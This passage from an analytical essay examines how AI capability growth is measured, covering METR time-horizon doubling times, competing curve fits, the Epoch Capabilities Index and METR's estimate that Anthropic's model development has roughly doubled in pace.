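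At the same time, METR switched its testing software from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Under Inspect, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both systems and found almost no difference, with o3 at 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. METR therefore attributes most of the change in horizons to the tasks and to chance.

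All of these doubling times predate the correction of 3 March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left those of the older models unchanged, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would rise from 151 days to 159, and between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 from 113 to 130. The effect is smaller if the older horizons fell too. The same error changes the doubling time more over nine months than over three years, and the 89-day estimate is the most sensitive to it.

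The 89-day doubling time also warrants caution because the fit since 2024 begins inside the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes, where doubling the horizon takes little extra ability. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes nine months later. That is one doubling every 80 days, compared with one every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, where the whole increase was above the flat region. Across these few models, the horizon grew faster when part of the increase was inside the flat region. But if the flat region were the whole explanation, the fast growth should have ended in 2025, and it appears to have continued in the models released in 2026.

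### The update of November 2026

By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, the best models had become too capable for TH1.1. METR published a new version on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks estimated to take humans far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. The article reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but that progress was weaker on tasks that need judgement.

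*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or a factor of ten a year, and falls between the January 2026 estimates of 89 and 131 days. Newsroom America says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's original estimate, in March 2025, was seven months. Four months is close to the January 2026 estimate for models since 2023. Comparing 3.6 months with four therefore makes the trend look almost unchanged, when the estimated doubling time has nearly halved since March 2025.

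Astra's result allows a rough test of the January trends, because OpenAI released the model in September 2026, after METR had fitted them. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending the trends from there by a little over nine months gives a horizon of 14 or 15 hours for the 196-day trend, 24 hours for the 131-day trend and 48 hours for the 89-day trend. Astra's result was "about a work week", which, taken as 40 hours, is between the last two and implies a doubling time of about 97 days. The long-run trend's figure was far too low, and the fastest trend's was closer than its short history gave reason to expect. However, "about a work week" is imprecise, and it comes from a different set of tasks.

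Forecasters also had to choose which trend to extrapolate. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Extrapolating the rate since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and by 5 March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She was right not to take the 12-hour estimate literally. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimates for those two models alone give a doubling time of about two months, which no long series of models supports.

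The longer tasks let METR measure the newest models, but the human times for these tasks are estimates. An error in the estimates would change the doubling time, because it would have little effect on the horizons of older models. If the estimated times were twice as long as they should be, Astra's true horizon would be 20 hours, and the doubling time since Opus 4.5 would be 148 days instead of 97. The doubling time since GPT-4 would change less, from 135 days to 151. Kinniment and colleagues mention the difficulty in the title of the November update, which continues "and are getting harder to measure".

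### Exponential, steeper or levelling off

A straight line on the logarithmic chart stands for exponential growth, and one can fit other curves to the same points. METR compared three of them for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. On a straight line in minutes, the horizon grows by the same number of minutes every month. On a hyperbola such as

h = A/(t* − t)

the horizon becomes infinite at the date t*, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The exponential curve fitted much better than either.

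That comparison rules out a very sharp acceleration, but not a mild one. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time is T + 0.9T + 0.81T and so on, which approaches 10T. Starting from 131 days, the horizon would become infinite after 1,310 days, or about three and a half years. Over the first few doublings, the curve would be hard to distinguish from a straight line because a 10% change in each is smaller than the uncertainty in the horizons.

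A curve of this kind could explain why the doubling time is shorter for later starting years, and why METR found that the fit since 2019 became slightly less linear with the new tasks. A single increase in speed could also explain both. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. If progress moved to a faster but constant rate around then, a fit that includes more of the earlier years would show a longer doubling time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

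The doubling time should keep falling if the curve is steepening, but stay at its new value if the trend changed speed only once. The November figure of about 110 days is longer than the 89 days METR found for the models of 2024 and 2025, so it does not support continued steepening. It does not rule out steepening either, because both the tasks and the models changed between the two estimates.

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 for the opposite shape. They took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling γ:

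h = γ / (1 + e^(−δ(t − t₀)))

The date t₀ is the inflection point, when the horizon is growing fastest in minutes per month and has reached half its ceiling. METR had considered such a curve in its original paper and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They aimed to show that the same data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, and did not claim that progress would stop.

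Their sigmoid followed the points closely, typically missing by about 5 minutes (a mean squared error of 27), compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential (340). But the comparison is biased towards the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When squared errors are measured in minutes, missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% counts twelve times as much as giving GPT-4 a horizon of 10 minutes instead of 5. When they are measured in logarithms, the GPT-4 error counts about fifty times as much as the 10% miss. The last few models therefore largely determined the sigmoid, and METR's exponential did poorly on a measure it was not fitted to minimise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable.

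The sigmoid is also easy to test because it has a ceiling. On the old tasks, METR had measured o3 at 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 at 109 in July, so the curve must have passed through roughly 100 minutes in early June. Its ceiling was therefore around 200 minutes. METR added Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, to its chart in December. Its estimate was 289 minutes, but the interval extended down to 110. Two months later, Opus 4.6 ruled out the sigmoid, since even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. The lower end for the early Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours.

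The failure of one sigmoid does not show that no ceiling exists. On any sigmoid, the growth rate at a given moment is

δ(1 − h/γ)

so at a tenth of the ceiling it is still 90% of what it was at the start. If the doubling time began at 131 days, it would have lengthened to only 146, which is within METR's interval of 107 to 161. Horizons could therefore be within a factor of ten of a permanent limit without any sign of it in the fit. METR gives a related reason for not using a logistic curve for the trend. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. This is a good argument against forecasting from a fitted ceiling, but it is equally an argument against taking a good exponential fit as proof that no ceiling is near.

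Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, a horizon is the product of two parts:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" stands for what a language model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" for what training in such reasoning adds. Each part follows its own sigmoid. In a simplified version with evenly spaced inflection points, the product of the sigmoids provably grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as one part after another levels off, and finally stops growing. A series of inventions, each with its own limit, can therefore look like one steady trend as long as new inventions keep arriving. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that there will be further breakthroughs.

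When Ge and colleagues fitted this model to METR's data, the inflection point fell in November 2024 for base ability and in June 2026 for reasoning. The error was 204, lower than that of METR's line, but the model has more parameters than the line, and they do not regard the comparison as rigorous. Because the data covered so few AI models, they could only check the model against the same data they had fitted it to.

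This version is harder to refute than the simple sigmoid, but it still limits growth. Each part grows by less than a factor of two after its inflection point, so the horizon can grow by less than a factor of four after June 2026, unless a new technique adds a third part. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate reported in November, they will quadruple in a little over seven months and pass that limit in early 2027.

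## Capability indices and claims of acceleration

A time horizon comes from a single collection of tasks, and by May 2026 METR's had become too easy for the best models. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, combines results from many tests, so its makers can add harder ones as old ones saturate. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before rests partly on an index closely related to the ECI.

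### One score from many benchmarks

Most models have results on only some of the available benchmarks, and a plain average would reward a model for having taken the easy ones. Epoch AI therefore uses a form of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. If α is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

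Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose models A and B score 27% and 88% on an easy benchmark, while B and C score 27% and 88% on a hard one, and both slopes are 1. Then B is three units above A, and C is three above B, so C is six above A. B's two scores also show that the hard benchmark is three units harder than the easy one. In practice the slopes are unknown too, and Epoch AI looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores.

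Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty does not change C − D, so every predicted score stays the same. Multiplying all these values by 10 also leaves the predicted scores unchanged if one divides every slope by 10. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions. Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 had a score of 2.7.

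GPT-6 Astra scores 167 and GPT-5 scores 150, an increase of 11%. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the two models would have 67 and 50, an increase of 34%. OpenAI released them almost 13 months apart, so the two-point formula gives a doubling time of about seven years with the original scores and about two and a half years with 100 subtracted. Subtracting 149 instead would shorten it to three months. The difference between the models is 17 points, or about 16 a year, in all three cases.

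Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rate for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. Rates measured over short periods are erratic because each score is uncertain by a few points. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, its o1 scored 142.7 in December, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025. These scores imply a rate of 23 points a year from o1-mini to o1 and 7 from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 142.6 to 147.3, is consistent with anything from no progress after o1 to 16 points a year.

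Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which also covers Anthropic's unreleased models. METR has an index called MCI, and its November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues describes in an appendix how they modelled it. Any such index has no doubling time if adding a constant to every score changes none of its predictions.

### From points to doublings

A gain of 15 points a year on the index is hard to interpret, so forecasters convert it into doublings of the time horizon, based on how the two measures rose together in past models. If the 80% horizon doubled with every five-point gain, 15 points a year would mean three doublings a year, or one every four months. Naam argues that extrapolating METR's horizon from ECI scores greatly overestimates the length of the real research tasks that AI can accomplish.

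The conversion also adds less evidence than it seems to, because it multiplies two rates:

doublings per point × points per year = doublings per year

Index points cancel out when a forecaster divides points per doubling of the time horizon by points per year. Calculating points per doubling requires models that have both a score and a horizon, and the horizons and release dates of those models already give a doubling time. If Astra's "about a work week" means 40 hours, its horizon is 11 times GPT-5's 214 minutes. That is 3.5 doublings over 17 points, or 4.9 points per doubling. Scores rose by 16 points a year between these two models, so the horizon doubled every 3.7 months. Dividing the 13 months between their releases by 3.5 doublings gives the same figure without the index.

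Converting an ECI score to a time horizon is useful for a model that has only the score, provided the exchange rate holds for that model. The rate is hard to estimate precisely even for models that have both. The table uses o3 and GPT-5, which are 2.9 ECI points apart, and METR's published time horizons for them.

| Horizon used | o3 | GPT-5 | Points per doubling | Doubling time at 15 points a year |
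|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, original tasks | 92 min | 137 min | 5.1 | 4.1 months |
| 80%, original tasks | 20 min | 25 min | 9.1 | 7.3 months |
| 50%, enlarged task set | 121 min | 214 min | 3.6 | 2.9 months |

The index scores add more uncertainty. The 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so the gap to GPT-5 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.7 points. A longer series of models gives a steadier average, but that average is a good guide to future models only if a point corresponds to the same number of doublings everywhere on the scale.

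### Whether every point is the same size

A rate in points per year also assumes that all points are equal, so that going from 150 to 155 is as much progress as going from 130 to 135. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI capability has equal units, and that an apparent acceleration may therefore come from the measure.

His argument starts from the difference between ordinal and interval scales. Almost any distortion of the scale preserves the order of the scores, but claims about speed require the distances between scores to be right.

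Distances on the ECI depend on the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the results just as well and would give different distances. Lewis considers this a minor problem by itself, because the overall picture would look much the same. He is more concerned that Epoch AI assumes the curves for all benchmarks differ only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models. The data are also thin, with about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

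The benchmarks also change as the models do, because researchers design them to tell apart the best models of the day. Around 2024 they produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to release models trained to reason. Lewis calculated that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He suspects that the index shifted towards the new models' strengths, and that some of their apparent gain in general capability therefore reflects the choice of tests.

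He finds a similar boundary in METR's tasks. The shortest quarter or so are mostly single steps from SWAA, and most of the rest are longer HCAST tasks that require many steps. If a task takes ten steps and a model's success rate on each rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 35% to 60%. A model that improves at a constant pace would therefore seem to speed up once it had mastered the single steps. The share of METR's tasks that the best models pass began to rise faster at about 25%, close to the boundary. On this account, the ECI and the time horizon both show an acceleration in 2024 because both began to test reasoning more heavily then.

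Lewis also questions whether growth in minutes is growth in ability. Each time the horizon doubles, models pass roughly 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks, so the same results look linear when measured by score and exponential when measured by horizon. He suggests that the time people need may itself grow exponentially with difficulty. Treating minutes as equal units of ability also implies, oddly, that one version update added more ability than the whole history of AI before it, since METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719.

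Researchers usually address doubts about a single measure by using several, since an acceleration that appears in all of them is unlikely to be a measurement artifact if their faults differ. But the ECI and METR's horizons may share a fault, because both became more demanding tests of coding and reasoning at about the same time. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale also supports Lewis's doubts about whether its units are equal. Lewis describes the evidence for his account of 2024 as far from conclusive.

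If a distorted scale makes points unusually easy to gain between 150 and 155, every developer's scores should rise faster in that range. If only one developer's scores do, the cause is more likely to be something about its models, although the tests may favour their particular strengths. Comparing developers over the same range of scores is therefore a better test for a real acceleration than finding the same bend in two charts.

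### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. It compared eight curves for each measure.

| Curve | Progress over time |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | The same gain every year |
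| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | At most one change of speed |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Speed rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Acceleration set by a power greater than 1 |
| Exponential | Acceleration by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | The score becomes infinite at a finite date |

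Because one of the measures is already a logarithm, an exponential curve there would mean that the horizon in minutes grows faster than exponentially.

A more flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted the results of later models. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the error in its predictions, then added one more data point and repeated. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. The main test was the average error over the next six months. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with four ways of preparing the data. One filled in the days between record-setting models with intermediate scores, so that releasing models more often would not by itself look like acceleration.

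Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models performed best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The ECI rates of 14 and 6 points a year fit this pattern, with a ratio of 2.3. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, so that index showed no acceleration.

These results support a faster pace after 2024 but do not show whether the pace is still increasing. On each individual measure, some of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. Although Epoch AI tested the split's predictions on later data, it decided to treat reasoning models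 separately with hindsight, after those models had appeared.

The WeirdML result fits two explanations. Epoch AI points out that models get only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. The acceleration would then be real but limited to the kinds of work developers train for. Lewis notes that WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, so it does not combine older and newer tests in a way that could create a false acceleration. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. A better test would need a fixed set of tasks outside programming and mathematics, some hard enough for new models and some easy enough for old ones. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks with such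 a wide range.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR reported a later acceleration at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

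In METR's main estimate, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concludes more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny, different choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

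If a point still corresponds to as many doublings as before, a 1.9-fold speed-up in points per year would mean that the doubling time of Anthropic's time horizons had fallen by the same factor, for example from four months to about two. Otherwise, the two factors would differ. METR's assessment does not depend on converting points to doublings, but it does assume that each point represents the same amount of progress. If each point since October 2025 represented only two-thirds as much progress as an earlier one, the true speed-up would be 1.27.

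The reference period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so its first six months came before the first reasoning models. If a company's scores had followed the two rates Epoch AI found, rising 6 points a year for those six months and 14 a year for the remaining 13 months, they would have risen at an average of 11.5 points a year over the period. If they then kept rising at 14, the company would appear to have sped up by a factor of 1.2 after October 2025, even though its pace had last changed in September 2024. Anthropic's series need not have followed these rates, but the example shows how a slow start can inflate a later comparison. The effect in this example is too small to account for a factor of 1.9.

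METR's estimate includes models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. Anthropic's own technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. The measured rate also depends on how such models are dated. If an analyst dated older models by release but new ones by the end of training, and release usually came two months after training ended, twelve months of progress would appear to have taken ten, and the measured rate would be 20% too high.

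METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without that contribution the rate would be about 1.2. On this simple split, the extra help from AI accounts for just under 40% of current progress. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

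Staff estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The evidence behind the 80% is mostly unavailable to outsiders. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work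 harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to rely largely on METR's judgement for the 80%. METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

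A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR later gave an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

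METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction, according to a German translation of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Besides the slow early growth that METR suspects, the estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

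### A steady frontier and a steeper company

The public ECI frontier has risen at a nearly constant rate since September 2024, while METR finds that Anthropic sped up a year later. These findings are compatible, partly because the public frontier excludes unreleased models. thezvi notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That argument no longer holds when the internal models are included.

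A frontier also includes only the best score at each date, whoever achieved it. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year and one company is 6 points behind it. If that company speeds up to 28.5 points a year, or 1.9 times the frontier's rate, it gains 13.5 points a year on the leaders and needs more than five months to catch up. Until then, the frontier keeps rising at 15 points a year. After that, the company's releases should make it steeper.

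When METR included all developers' models, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: either Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The first would mean that part of the 1.9 came from a starting point that was too low, while the second would make it more plausible that the acceleration is real and strongest at Anthropic.

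Catching up could account for some of the difference between one company and the frontier. A company that is behind can adopt methods that others have already shown to work, so it may improve quickly even if the field's rate of discovery doesn't change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's three internal models as better than any the public has seen. Since a company in the lead has nobody to copy, catching up could explain Anthropic's rise to the level of the best public models but not its progress beyond that, unless other companies had equally good unreleased models.

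Higher spending is another possible cause, and METR's finding about training compute only partly rules it out. If training compute grows by the same factor every year, it adds about the same number of points in both periods, so other causes must explain why the second is faster. If growth in training compute produced half of the earlier progress, for instance, progress from everything else would have to become 2.8 times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast. Hiring, better data or more experiments could explain some of that increase. METR had data on staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. Readers cannot check how METR separated these causes, because the redactions cover most of the relevant evidence.

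The effects of spending and of using AI are also hard to separate in principle. A company that runs more AI agents on its research spends more on computation, so an analyst could attribute the resulting progress to either. Whether the faster pace can last depends on which is the main cause. If the gains come mainly from a larger budget, the budget must keep growing to sustain them. If better models make each dollar of research more productive, the next models could speed up the work again without a matching rise in spending.

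Once Anthropic releases its internal models, the public will be able to check the size of the acceleration, though not its cause. If those models are as far ahead as METR's estimate implies, the ECI frontier should then rise clearly faster than 14 to 16 points a year. If the frontier stays on its earlier trend, either the AECI overstated the gains or other developers' models had set the frontier while Anthropic caught up.

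## Other tasks, higher reliability and real work

METR's time horizons come almost entirely from software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score, so a doubling time from these tasks may not apply to other work. In another field, the horizon on a given date may be longer or shorter, and it may grow at a different rate. If a field's horizon is a tenth as long as software's and both double every four months, the field stays 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, behind. If the two horizons start out equal but software's doubles every four months and the field's every eight, the ratio between them doubles every eight months.

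### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, covering subjects including science questions, mathematics contests, computer use and self-driving. METR took model scores from results others had published, instead of rerunning the models, and combined those scores with measured or estimated human times.

A published score is often a single percentage for a whole benchmark, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the logistic curve. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks, where a model's logit falls by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, and calculated the horizon that would give the published score.

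This assumption can greatly change the estimated doubling time. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 2-minute, 8-minute and 32-minute tasks. With a slope of 0.6, a score of 60% gives a horizon of 14 minutes, and a score of 90% gives 2.6 hours. If the true slope is 0.3, the same scores give 22 minutes and 27 hours. The improvement from 60% to 90% is then 6.2 doublings instead of 3.4, so the doubling time is little more than half as long. METR checked the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with separate scores for easy, medium and hard ones. The true slope was much steeper than 0.6, and the shortcut overstated both the horizon of o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the rate of growth. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's results were usually within 25% of the original method's.

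| Field | 50% horizon, first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use through a screen or web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

Time horizons for computer use were much shorter but grew at a similar rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or 23 months at four months per doubling, which agrees with METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. Difficulty with clicking accurately may partly explain the gap. OSWorld is one of the two computer-use benchmarks, and its developers attributed 75% of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

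Self-driving improved more slowly than software. METR used a different method for it, because the time a car drives between failures is already a usable measure, and found about 0.6 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 1.5. Applying the four-month doubling time from software to Tesla's cars would have given a factor of 8.

Many of the human times are estimates, and they affect the growth rate as well as the level. The shortest doubling time, about 3 months, comes from Mock AIME, a set of problems modelled on an American mathematics contest. Contestants have 180 minutes for 15 questions. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives times of roughly 5 to 24 minutes. It then lengthened these times to allow for people who fail, using estimated success rates from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last.

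Dividing each question's time by its success rate, as METR did for OSWorld, makes the last question a four-hour task and increases the gap between the easiest and hardest questions from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. If a series of models masters the full range of questions in the same number of months either way, a doubling time of 3 months with this adjustment would be about 7 months without it. METR did not adjust its own tasks this way in its original paper, so a difference in doubling time between two fields can come from how task length is defined.

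METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it points out that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would bias the measured growth rates upwards. The benchmarks also leave out most of the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Tasks whose length says little

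A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% (a slope below 0.25).

Video questions failed this test because accuracy fell only slowly as videos got longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in these groups are 1 and 42 minutes, the log-odds of a correct answer fell by only about 0.14 per doubling of video length. Extending that trend puts the 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, which is longer than any video tested. To check whether long irrelevant stretches were responsible, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the part of each video needed for the answer. The length of that part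 made little or no difference to accuracy either. METR suspects that a question about a long video often takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video.

Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with what the jobs paid. One could still calculate a "dollar horizon" from such data and fit a doubling time to it, but the result would mean very little.

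Even where a time horizon makes sense, it can be far above METR's figure on some tasks and below it on others, so no single number of minutes describes a model's ability on all of them. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* gives the example of finding information in long texts, which AI systems do quickly but which would take most people days of reading. At the time, people completed about 73% of the tasks on OSWorld, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%.

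### Whether 50% is enough

METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that 50% is an arbitrary and low bar, and that the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. He argued that AI would still have plenty of room to improve on METR's existing tasks if the bar were 80% or 95% success.

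How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A reader commenting on Marcus's post contrasts research, where a person checks the output and discards the failures, with a product that goes straight to customers. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, delegating the task and redoing it after a failure takes 20 + 0.54 × 180 = 117 minutes on average, about a third less than doing it by hand. If nobody checks the result and a mistake does more damage than the work was worth, using the same agent leaves the user worse off.

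The usual answer to the objection is that the rate is the same at both levels of success. Marcus grants that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape, and Witkin, another critic, describes the rates of improvement as similar. METR expects a similar trend at still higher levels. It does not publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Extending the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. One badly written task in a hundred would also be enough to produce all the failures that a 99% success rate permits.

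The 80% horizon is 1.39/b doublings below the 50% horizon, where b is the slope of the logistic curve. If b stays the same from model to model, the two horizons have the same doubling time. If b falls, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon.

The 50% and 80% horizons diverged with Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the model's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon rose from 137 minutes to 289, a doubling time of 3.3 months. The 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27, a doubling time of 32 months.

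The 80% horizon has since caught up again on METR's tasks. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, gives METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours, up from 25 minutes for GPT-5 eight months earlier. That is 3.3 doublings, or one every two and a half months, though the rate is rough because the task set changed in between. The claim that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at a similar rate therefore holds reasonably well over a long series of METR's results, but not from one model to the next.

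### OpenAI's research tasks

The gap between the two levels may have widened in real work at OpenAI. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

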